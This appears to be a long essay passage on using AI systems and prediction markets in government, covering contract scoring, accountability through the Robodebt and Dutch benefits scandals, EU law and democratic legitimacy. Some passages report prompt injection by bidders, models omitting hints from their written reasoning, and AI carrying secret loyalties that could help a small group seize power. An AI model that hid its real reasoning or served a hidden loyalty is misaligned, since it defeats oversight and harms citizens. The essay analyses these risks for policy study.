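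A city could use the same method for contracts. Suppose it awards 1,000 a year, and models from several companies score every bid. After the scores are submitted, the city picks 50 contracts at random, and a panel of people scores those bids without seeing the models' scores. If one model's scores are typically 4 points away from the panel's and another's are 12 points away, the city gives the first model more weight on the other 950 contracts. No model's owner knows in advance which contracts the panel will examine, so a model has to do well on all of them.

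Random checks would also discourage rigging. Someone who rigs one contract has a 5% chance of the panel checking it, but someone who rigs 20 has about a 65% chance of at least one check. The panel would still have to recognise the problem, and it would probably approve a bid that looks normal because a rival was threatened.

In September 2025, the month Albania announced its AI minister, Buterin warned against letting one AI hand out money. He argued that applicants would use prompt injections to get themselves paid. Bidders for public contracts could do the same. He preferred an open contest between models, in which anyone could demand a check by a human jury. A hidden instruction written for one model might fail on the others, and losing bidders would have a good reason to look for it.

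This is the most promising of the designs for governing with AI, because it assumes that some of the builders will have bad motives. It works best where people can recognise a good answer. A panel can judge a cleaning firm's bid and find out a year later whether the hospitals were clean, but it can't check a model's claim that a tax reform would raise welfare over twenty years. For large policies, the competition would therefore reward models for matching the panel's opinion, including its mistakes. Even for small contracts, someone has to choose the panel and decide which models may enter, and an agency that controlled both could still get the winners it wanted.

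## Deciding who answers when the machine is wrong

An AI system that scores bids could give a hospital cleaning contract to a firm that leaves the wards dirty, and patients could fall ill. They would want to know why the firm won, and who would compensate them and prevent a repeat. Albania's opposition raised this problem when it asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake. Decision markets have the same problem because the people whose trades passed a harmful law may be anonymous.

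### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's common use as a loose term for good government. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answering to parliament is an example. In *Public Accountability*, Bovens (2005) points out that the actor can also be a whole agency and the forum can be the general public.

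In a decision market, it is hard even to identify who made a decision. The proposer wrote the law, the legislature wrote the welfare measure, and thousands of traders each moved the price a little. Suppose the law on flats near stations lets a landlord demolish a building, and a tenant loses her home. The traders don't have to explain to her or anyone else why they favoured the law, and they may never have thought about tenants.

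Traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a stronger motive to be right than most official advisers have. But that money goes to other traders, not to the tenant, and their losses don't depend on what happened to her. If the welfare measure ends high, people who backed the law make money even though she lost her home. Voters in a referendum don't give reasons or pay compensation either, but in most countries ministers and officials make the bulk of decisions, and a parliament or court can question them.

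An AI system can write down reasons for every decision, but as with its scores for bids, those reasons may not be what produced the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a government would have to test this before relying on a log of reasons.

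Human officials also invent reasons after the fact, but a tribunal can question an official under oath, compare her answers with her emails, and punish her if she lied. It can also question an AI system and rerun it with different facts, which may even be more informative, but there is no obvious way to punish the system. Somebody therefore has to decide which person or organisation will bear the consequences.

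### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. We traditionally hold its maker or operator responsible, but this is fair only if they have enough control over the machine, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither could have predicted. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

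People who choose to deploy a machine can be responsible for its errors even if they can't predict each one. A zookeeper can't predict when a tiger will attack, but he knows that tigers do, and we blame him if he leaves the cage open. Similarly, if a welfare office decides 400,000 claims with a system that wrongly refuses one in 1,000, it should expect about 400 wrongful refusals. Not knowing in advance which claims those will be doesn't excuse the office from providing a way to find and repay the people affected.

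This objection doesn't close the gap completely. An office might test a system thoroughly, monitor it and still cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw. Blaming its staff would then be unfair. But the victim may need money and an explanation more than a culprit, and the law can provide both without finding fault. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. A government could accept the same liability for its AI systems and for laws passed by a market.

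That leaves a gap in blame, which matters because blame deters carelessness. The gap probably matters less than Matthias suggests, since organisations can make someone responsible in advance by giving them the job of watching the system and the power to stop it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued similarly in 2015 that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility.

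### Blaming the nearest person

Responsibility can also be wrongly assigned to someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 Air France crash. Operators took most of the blame even when they had limited control. The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but the moral version protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

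The Air France crash shows how this happens. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, and 228 people died, but the automation had also left them with little practice for this. MIT Technology Review cites research showing that people have always been poor at taking over at the last minute in an emergency.

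The pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was partly at fault. Elish's work doesn't show how often operators take undeserved blame, because she picked a few famous accidents rather than sampling.

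In government, the nearest operator would often be the official who signs the AI's recommendations. If she has 12 minutes for each file, her signature mainly identifies her to investigators. A fairer rule would also hold responsible whoever set her caseload.

### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Beach (2026) explains the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, she had to explain the difference or repay the money.

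Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She earned $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging treats her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, an unemployed person gets $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200. While out of work, she correctly claimed the full $600. With an assumed income of $1,000, her entitlement falls to $200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for $5,200, although she reported everything correctly.

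The method gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Compliance officers had previously done parts of this work by hand. The new system filled any gap in a person's answers with the averaged figure, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017. The scheme covered payments back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so people could need years-old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

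The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, took tax refunds and emptied bank accounts. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes a Melbourne mother who lost A$11,500 from her account without warning. The Federal Court's judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

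Several bodies could have stopped this. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 projected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Later, a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept applying the method to everyone else. An appeal system can therefore work well for individuals and still leave a faulty rule in place, unless someone is required to act on repeated rulings against it.

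In July 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The commission also concluded that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept silent.

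Officials faced slow and mostly mild consequences. The Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. According to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, possible sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. These had little effect on officials who had already left.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. More than 1,200 complaints followed. According to Sorensen's *Mistake or misconduct?*, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had stayed involved despite declaring a conflict of interest. After a new investigation without him, NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had misled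 the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

Taxpayers bore most of the cost. In June 2026 the court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to the settlement of about A$112 million it approved in 2021. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected. Up to a fifth of the new settlement will pay for the claims process, the lawyers and the company that helped fund the case. The last victims may not get their money until July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

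Robodebt used no machine learning, and anyone who understood its method could predict its errors with simple arithmetic, so it did not create the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. The royal commission, the courts and the NACC all identified who had done what, but only years later and with access to thousands of internal documents.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority caused similar harm with a system that did learn from data. From 2013 it used a statistical model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in its 2021 study *Xenophobic Machines* that officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether the reason was sensible.

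A high score harmed parents because of the rules applied afterward. Suppose a family's childcare cost €18,000 a year, of which the state paid €15,000 and the parents owed €3,000. If the parents could prove they had paid €2,500 of their share but not the rest, the tax authority could demand the whole €15,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The tax authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters on thin evidence and refused to let them repay in instalments.

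Tens of thousands of parents received wrongful demands, and some lost their homes or jobs. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 and offered each affected parent at least €30,000.

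The resignation of the whole cabinet was weaker accountability than it appeared, because Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and formed the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Compensation has also been slow, partly because officials had to reconstruct each family's case.

Neither scandal involved modern AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch model was far simpler than a current language model. A better model might have avoided some of the errors, since it would probably have flagged an income of $1,000 a fortnight for a person with no job. But it would not have corrected a misleading Cabinet proposal or a rule that turned a €500 shortfall into a €15,000 bill. Both governments also made citizens prove their innocence to an office that couldn't or wouldn't explain its case, so the citizens were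 harmed before any operator was.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, a person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The third matters most for governments, because a parliament can authorise an automated system if it writes adequate protections into the law.

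A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, which argued that it only produced scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI system whose advice officials nearly always follow would probably count as making the decision.

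In February 2025 the court ruled on explanations in the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. This standard suits AI systems fairly well, because an agency can change one fact, run the system again and report the difference without trusting the system's own description of its reasoning.

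These rights cover only decisions about individual living people, so a company that loses a public tender can't use them. Our tenant couldn't use them against a general housing law chosen by a market, but she could if an automated system then cancelled her housing benefit.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Their makers must keep technical documentation, build in logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system, assign trained staff to supervise it, and tell people when it helps decide their cases. A person harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

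Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Benefits systems fall under the earlier date. The list of high-risk uses does not mention awarding public contracts or choosing national policies, so an AI system could face stricter rules when it decides one family's benefits than when it recommends cutting everyone's.

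### Who may hand over the power

A government also needs legal authority to let a machine or a market decide. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. That suits a routine tax assessment but would rule out weighing one bidder's quality against another's price. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that a private corporation could help run a telephone subsidy because the corporation only advised the regulator, which made the final decisions. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of Diella.

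In Australia, the tax office sent a man called Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, for about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018 the Federal Court held, by majority, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Requiring a human decision might protect people from machines, but here it let the agency disown its own letter. Laws with this requirement should therefore also state that the agency is bound by the messages its machines send.

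To make a market binding, a law would have to let the market's price trigger other laws. Many countries already do something similar when they raise pensions automatically as an official inflation figure goes up. But a statistics office has to explain how it calculated that figure, while private traders set a market price for reasons of their own. A court might well decide that the market transfers lawmaking power to the traders, which in many countries would require a change to the constitution.

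### A checklist

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and an explanation in plain language. It also recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts and that a public body have the power to audit them. *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, says ministers accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. But in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions. The two scandals suggest adding a named official, compensation and a power to suspend the system.

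| Requirement | Binding market | Binding AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Named official who answers for the result | Only if the law appoints one | Only if the law appoints one |
| Reasons for the decision | No; a price gives none | Partly; tests can show which facts mattered |
| Appeal to a person | For how a law applies to someone, but not for the traders' choice | Yes, with enough staff |
| Independent audit | Yes, if auditors can identify traders | Yes, if the agency keeps each version and its records |
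| Compensation | Yes, from public money or a levy on trading | Yes, from public money |
| Power to suspend | Yes, but it can distort prices | Yes |

Of the six items, reasons are the hardest for a market to provide. The proposer could publish a case for the law and answer questions, and the government could withhold part of the reward until she did. But traders might have bought for different reasons. A country that uses a binding market would have to accept that nobody can fully explain why a law passed, and rely more on the other five items.

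Appeals need a rule, which Robodebt lacked, that makes repeated reversals trigger a review of the method itself. For example, if reviewers overturn ten decisions for the same reason, the agency should have to stop using the method behind them until an independent body has examined it, and then check every other case in which it used that method. Because the agency has already located the people it billed (433,000 under Robodebt), it should also repay those it wrongly charged without waiting for each one to make a claim.

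If an exchange refunds bets on a law when an official suspends it, the law can pass when it should fail. Suppose a law is equally likely to leave the welfare measure at 0.70 or 0.50, while rejecting it would leave the measure at 0.62. The law's average is 0.60, so it should fail. Now suppose an official would suspend it in four out of five of the bad cases, too late to undo the harm, and the exchange would then refund all bets on it. The refunds would spare traders most of the losses from bad outcomes, so the "adopted" contract would be worth about 0.67 and the law would pass. To prevent this, the exchange should let the bets stand after a suspension, so that people who backed a harmful law still lose their money.

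## Judging whether citizens would still rule

Citizens could lose control of how they are governed even if their government named a responsible official, heard every appeal and compensated everyone it harmed. Suppose an AI system runs a town better than the elected council ever did. The schools improve, the air gets cleaner and taxes fall. But residents cannot find out why the system made a decision or change it by voting. Whether they have grounds for complaint depends on what makes a government legitimate, meaning what gives it the right to make and enforce rules.

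### Good results or a say in the decision

*The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher's philosophy article about government by algorithm, contrasts two views of when a way of making decisions is legitimate. On the instrumental view, it is legitimate if it produces good results. On the procedural view, the people it affects must be able to take part, understand what is going on and contest it, whatever the results.

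Danaher prefers a mixed view that counts both results and procedure, because he thinks either one alone leads to odd conclusions. Someone who cared only about results could approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and someone who cared only about procedure could approve of a respectful process that plainly led to a terrible decision. Jakobson, in *Will AI turn voters into livestock?*, an opinion piece for Estonia's public broadcaster, leans towards procedure. She expects AI would make a fairly effective authoritarian ruler, but says democracy rests on people's right to decide what kind of society they want, even if their decisions are slow and contradictory.

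Under futarchy, representatives may set the welfare measure because they were elected, and the market may choose policies because its choices are supposed to produce good results. The case for the market therefore needs evidence that decision markets choose national policies well, which the trials so far don't provide. Futarchy does better on procedure than one might expect, since anyone with money can trade and a citizen can contest a law by betting against it. But such a bet can express only the opinion that the law will lower the welfare measure, so a tenant who expects the law on flats to raise the measure but thinks it unfair to tenants can't use the market to object.

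Defenders of a governing AI could claim the same mixed legitimacy for it if citizens set its goal. Citizens would need someone independent to judge the results, since an AI that also produced the statistics would be evaluating itself. They also disagree about which results are good, so even someone who judges governments only by results needs a procedure for settling that disagreement.

### Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best

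Even if somebody reliably knew which policies were best, it might not follow that they should rule. The philosopher David Estlund examined an argument that they should, in order to reject it. In Danaher's summary, it runs as follows:

- Some outcomes are better than others regardless of how people decide on them, and we should judge governments by those outcomes.
- In any society, some people know better than others how to reach the good outcomes.
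- If so, government is more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
- Therefore, government is more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in the people who know best.

Estlund calls rule by those who know more an epistocracy. He can accept that some people know more, but he denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. A doctor who knows which operation a patient needs must still get her permission. Laws bind people who never gave permission, so Estlund requires a justification that they could all reasonably accept. Many citizens could reasonably suspect that a group chosen for its knowledge is biased, even if nobody can show how.

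Danaher uses a broader definition of epistocracy, in which the favoured group can change from one decision to the next. Futarchy fits that definition because traders who understand housing would decide the law on flats, and other traders would decide the next law. This avoids a permanent ruling class, and nobody has to choose the favoured group. A defender could add that people often accept a procedure without accepting each result, as when a central bank sets interest rates. This is a good answer as long as an elected legislature can abolish the procedure.

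### Danaher's argument about algorithms

Danaher's "algocracy" is not a seizure of power by computers. He means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people in the system can do, even if officials still sign everything. His argument has two premises:

- Legitimate ways of making decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
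- Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that a government could adopt many such systems, each for a good reason, until citizens were as dependent as the workers.

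Danaher argues that citizens must be able to question the factors a system relies on, though they don't need every technical detail. A taxpayer might know that a program looks for likely tax evaders without knowing which facts raise her score. In Danaher's view, a state that respects people as equals can't use force against them when they know only the system's purpose. Existing governments often fail this test too, since few citizens understand tax law or a central bank's economic model. Danaher agrees that people already defer to experts, but thinks we should overcome this if we can. That seems right, but it makes algocracy a worse case of a problem governments already have.

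Another reply is that obscurity is harmful only when it hides wrongs. If tests showed that a system treated similar people alike and respected their rights, its inner workings might not matter. But the testers would have to know which wrongs to look for, and the people best placed to tell them often can't see how the system handled their own cases.

The premise about algorithms is easier to dispute, because engineers could try to build systems that people understand. Danaher sees three obstacles to this. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems often can't show why they produced a result, and each program interacts with many others. With the language models developed since he wrote, a citizen who would never read a 400-page bill can ask a chatbot how the bill would affect her rent. AI could therefore help people understand laws, while also making it harder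 to understand how the government chose them.

Algorithms can help catch tax evaders and may be less biased than officials, so Danaher doesn't recommend resisting them altogether. He considers four ways to keep people involved and doubts that any would be enough by itself.

| Proposal | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|
| People review the algorithm's decisions | They may not understand them, or may depend on a few experts who do |
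| Drugs or implants improve people's thinking | Modest improvements wouldn't let anyone follow a system that handles billions of data points |
| Citizens use cameras and sensors to watch officials | More data doesn't explain how an algorithm reached its result |
| Every citizen has a personal AI assistant | She depends on whoever built it, and may simply do what it recommends |

His evidence on assistants comes from chess, where teams of people and computers for a time played better than either alone. A top player could weaken such a team by overruling the computer too often. If government worked the same way, the citizens who deferred most to their assistants would get the best results.

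Danaher's mixed view is in tension with his premise that legitimate decisions *must* allow participation. On the mixed view, better results can make up for some loss of participation. If participation is an absolute requirement, no improvement in results could compensate for losing it. If it isn't, the argument shows only that algocracy has a drawback, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. The weaker reading is more plausible, because it would allow a city to use software to time its traffic lights without also allowing software to write its criminal law.

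### Whether betting gives the rich more say

Elections give each citizen one vote, while a market gives more influence to people with more money. Hanson answers that rich traders lose money when they know no more than the others, but whether this answer works depends on how fast they lose it.

Suppose 1,000 citizens each bring $100 to the "adopted" market for the law on flats and expect the measure to end at 0.58. One investor brings $300,000 and expects 0.62. Everyone bets cautiously, spending money on contracts that pay the measure and contracts that pay 1 minus the measure in proportion to her own estimate. The price is then the average estimate weighted by money:

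(100,000 × 0.58 + 300,000 × 0.62) / 400,000 = 0.61.

If the "rejected" price is 0.58, the law passes by 0.03, although 1,000 of the 1,001 traders think it will have no effect. If they are right and the measure ends at 0.58, the investor loses about $378, roughly an eighth of one percent of his stake. He could make the same mistake on hundreds of laws before losing half his money, and each bet might take years to settle.

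Bolder traders with enough money would correct the price sooner, which is part of Hanson's answer. That answer is weakest for the decisions that matter most, national laws judged by twenty-year measures, because it works best in a busy market whose bets settle quickly.

It also doesn't fully address the procedural complaint. Suppose a nurse and an investment fund both know that a hospital reform will fail, but only the fund has enough money to move the market price. Hanson could say that this doesn't matter, because the market only estimates facts and the nurse has an equal vote on values. That won't satisfy someone who thinks citizens should have an equal part in the whole decision. However, wealth already buys influence through lobbying and campaign donations, and people who use it that way don't lose money for being wrong.

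Citizens may also fail to notice whose money has moved a price. For *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Polymarket for four months and interviewed 27 people as they used it. They concluded that the site's design hides the influence of very large traders, making a price look like the consensus of a crowd. A sample this small can't show how often large traders distort prices or how many people are misled. But a government that acted on prices could easily publish the number of traders and the share of the money held by the ten largest.

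### Who can change the goal, the code or the model

Citizens who control the official goal may still not control what the system does.

| What someone could change | Who could change it | What citizens would see |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare formula | The legislature | A public bill |
| The lead a law needs in order to pass | Whoever writes the exchange's rules | A technical notice, if the law requires one |
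| An AI system's written instructions | The agency that runs it | Nothing, unless the agency publishes them |
| The AI model | Its supplier | Possibly nothing, because the name and the screen stay the same |

Less visible changes can matter as much as a new formula. A legislature might spend a year debating how much weight to give health in the measure, and then a routine update could change how the model estimates health. As one precaution, officials can keep a set of past cases and rerun them after every update. If 30 of 1,000 decisions change, they can examine those 30 before putting the new version into use.

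This would catch accidental changes, but not a secret loyalty built into a model that behaves normally until a particular name or date appears in its input. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could help a small group seize power, partly through such loyalties. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop it. AI systems that did those jobs would remove this check.

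Secret loyalties are one of three dangers they describe. A head of government could also openly replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally, or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Outsiders plotting to seize power with AI would face serious obstacles. Software can't occupy a parliament building, so they would still need soldiers or many robots. Their rivals would probably have capable AI too. The plotters would also have to trust the systems that took power for them, with few human helpers to check whether those systems were still under their control. These obstacles matter less for a president who already commands the army and only needs officials to stop resisting.

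Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore part of the lost check. But then the developers would decide what counts as unlawful, and their systems could refuse orders from an elected government as well as from a tyrant. Using different suppliers for different ministries would help without raising this problem, because no single supplier could then control them all. Futarchy would offer little protection by itself. It spreads decisions among many traders, but somebody still has to enforce the laws chosen by the market.

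### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse to act. If AI took over this work, governments would have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy or content.

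Suppose a government collects $80 billion of its $100 billion revenue by taxing people's wages and spending. A general strike that stops a quarter of this activity costs the government $20 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the $100 billion, the same strike costs only $2.5 billion. Elections might continue as before, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring voters between elections.

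Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. They also expect the changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. In the milder version of their scenario, people are rich and safe but have little influence. In the worst version, they can't meet their basic needs.

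This is a particular problem for futarchy. Its legislature could keep voting on the welfare measure long after anyone needed to respect the vote.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway found oil and remained a democracy, apparently because it already had strong institutions. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but do little work and no military service. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these countries still depend on other people's work, and that nobody has seen a democracy that needs hardly any of its citizens.

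Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats technology as the main force in history and shows a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. The scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could similarly lead to conflict, new laws or a reversal well before AI made anyone powerless.

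There are signs of such a reaction. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, describes protests and growing hostility to AI in the United States, where nearly eight in ten people think it is urgent for the government to pursue regulation. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that resistance would become less effective as AI improved surveillance and policing. If both sides are right, resistance has the best chance of working while governments still depend on people, and citizens who wait for proof that their influence is disappearing may act too late.

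### What people say they want

Some polls suggest that many people would welcome rule by AI. In 2019, IE University in Madrid found that 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, it asked about replacing some members of parliament with an AI, and 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. The questions differed, so the results don't show that support doubled.

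Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested opinion more carefully in April 2019. They recruited 572 people from a German online panel and gave each person one of three short texts about how the European Union sets its annual budget. In one text politicians decided, in another an AI system decided, and in the third an AI system made proposals that politicians then passed. Participants rated the process on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the ratings of the two arrangements involving AI with those of politicians alone.

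| Question | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can citizens influence the decision? | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Is the process fair, satisfactory and appropriate? | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Will it achieve its goals? | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Do you accept and agree with the decision? | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

Participants rated AI alone below politicians on every question, including whether it would achieve its goals, where one might expect a machine to have the advantage. They were not especially fond of the existing system either, giving politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence. The sample was better educated than the public, and the text didn't explain what the AI would count as a good budget.

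A later experiment found a similar result for advice from AI. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines, using quotas for age, gender and education. Some read that a citizens' council selected the sites, and others that an AI system proposed them. A public authority made the final decision in both cases. People thought the council version gave citizens slightly more influence, but there was no detectable difference in how fair or effective they found the two. Describing energy as a matter of national security made no clear difference either.

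The comparison isn't purely about AI, because few real planning decisions involve a citizens' council. Lünich and colleagues collected their survey responses in summer 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so opinions may have changed. They cite a representative German survey from 2023 in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. Rose describes more recent American polls, but these are about who should regulate AI, and support for regulating AI is weak evidence of whether people would let it govern.

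Even a clear majority for AI over politicians in a poll would be weak evidence of consent. Respondents compare politicians they know with a machine they have to imagine, and each may imagine one that shares their own goals. Suppose 49 people out of 100 prefer parliament and 51 prefer "an AI". Of the 51, 17 imagine an AI run by a ministry, 17 one run by a private company, and 17 one run by an independent court. If each of the 51 prefers parliament to the other two kinds of AI, parliament would beat any one of the three by 83 votes to 17.

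The answer may also just express dislike of politicians. In a real election in Cheyenne, about 3% of voters chose a candidate who promised to follow a chatbot, although obscure candidates usually do badly anyway. To consent, citizens would need to know who built the system, what its goal was and how they could remove it, and then vote for it on those terms. They would also need to be able to change their minds.

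### Keeping the power to stop

The simplest way to protect that ability is an expiry date. A law that allows a binding market or AI system could lapse after five years unless the legislature renews it, so that supporters have to make their case again. The law should also guarantee that the exchange settles existing bets after the scheme ends. Otherwise, traders with twenty-year contracts could claim that closing the market would take their money.

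Citizens also need a way to end the scheme early that doesn't go through the scheme itself. If repealing futarchy required the market's approval, traders might correctly forecast that repeal would lower measured welfare, and repeal would be blocked. Citizens willing to accept lower measured welfare in return for more say would then have no way to make that trade. An ordinary majority in the legislature should be enough to repeal the scheme, possibly in two votes a few months apart so that one unpopular decision doesn't end it.

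At least elections, courts, the police, the army and the rules for changing the goal should stay outside the scheme from the start, because citizens would need them to take power back. Elsewhere, a government could begin with decisions it can easily reverse, such as parking charges or small grants. It would lose whatever a market or AI could contribute to larger questions, but it would learn how the system fails before the failures became serious.

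All of this depends on some people still knowing how to govern without the system. Suppose a benefits office has 200 officers who decide 400,000 claims a year, and an AI takes over the work. The office could keep 20 officers to decide a random tenth of the claims themselves. If the government had to switch the AI off, those 20 could handle only 40,000 claims a year at first. But if each experienced officer could train four new ones in six months, the office would have 100 officers after six months and more than enough within a year. An office that had dismissed everyone would have nobody to do the training. Keeping the 20 officers would cost 20 salaries a year, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut them, because in a normal year the AI could do their work for less.
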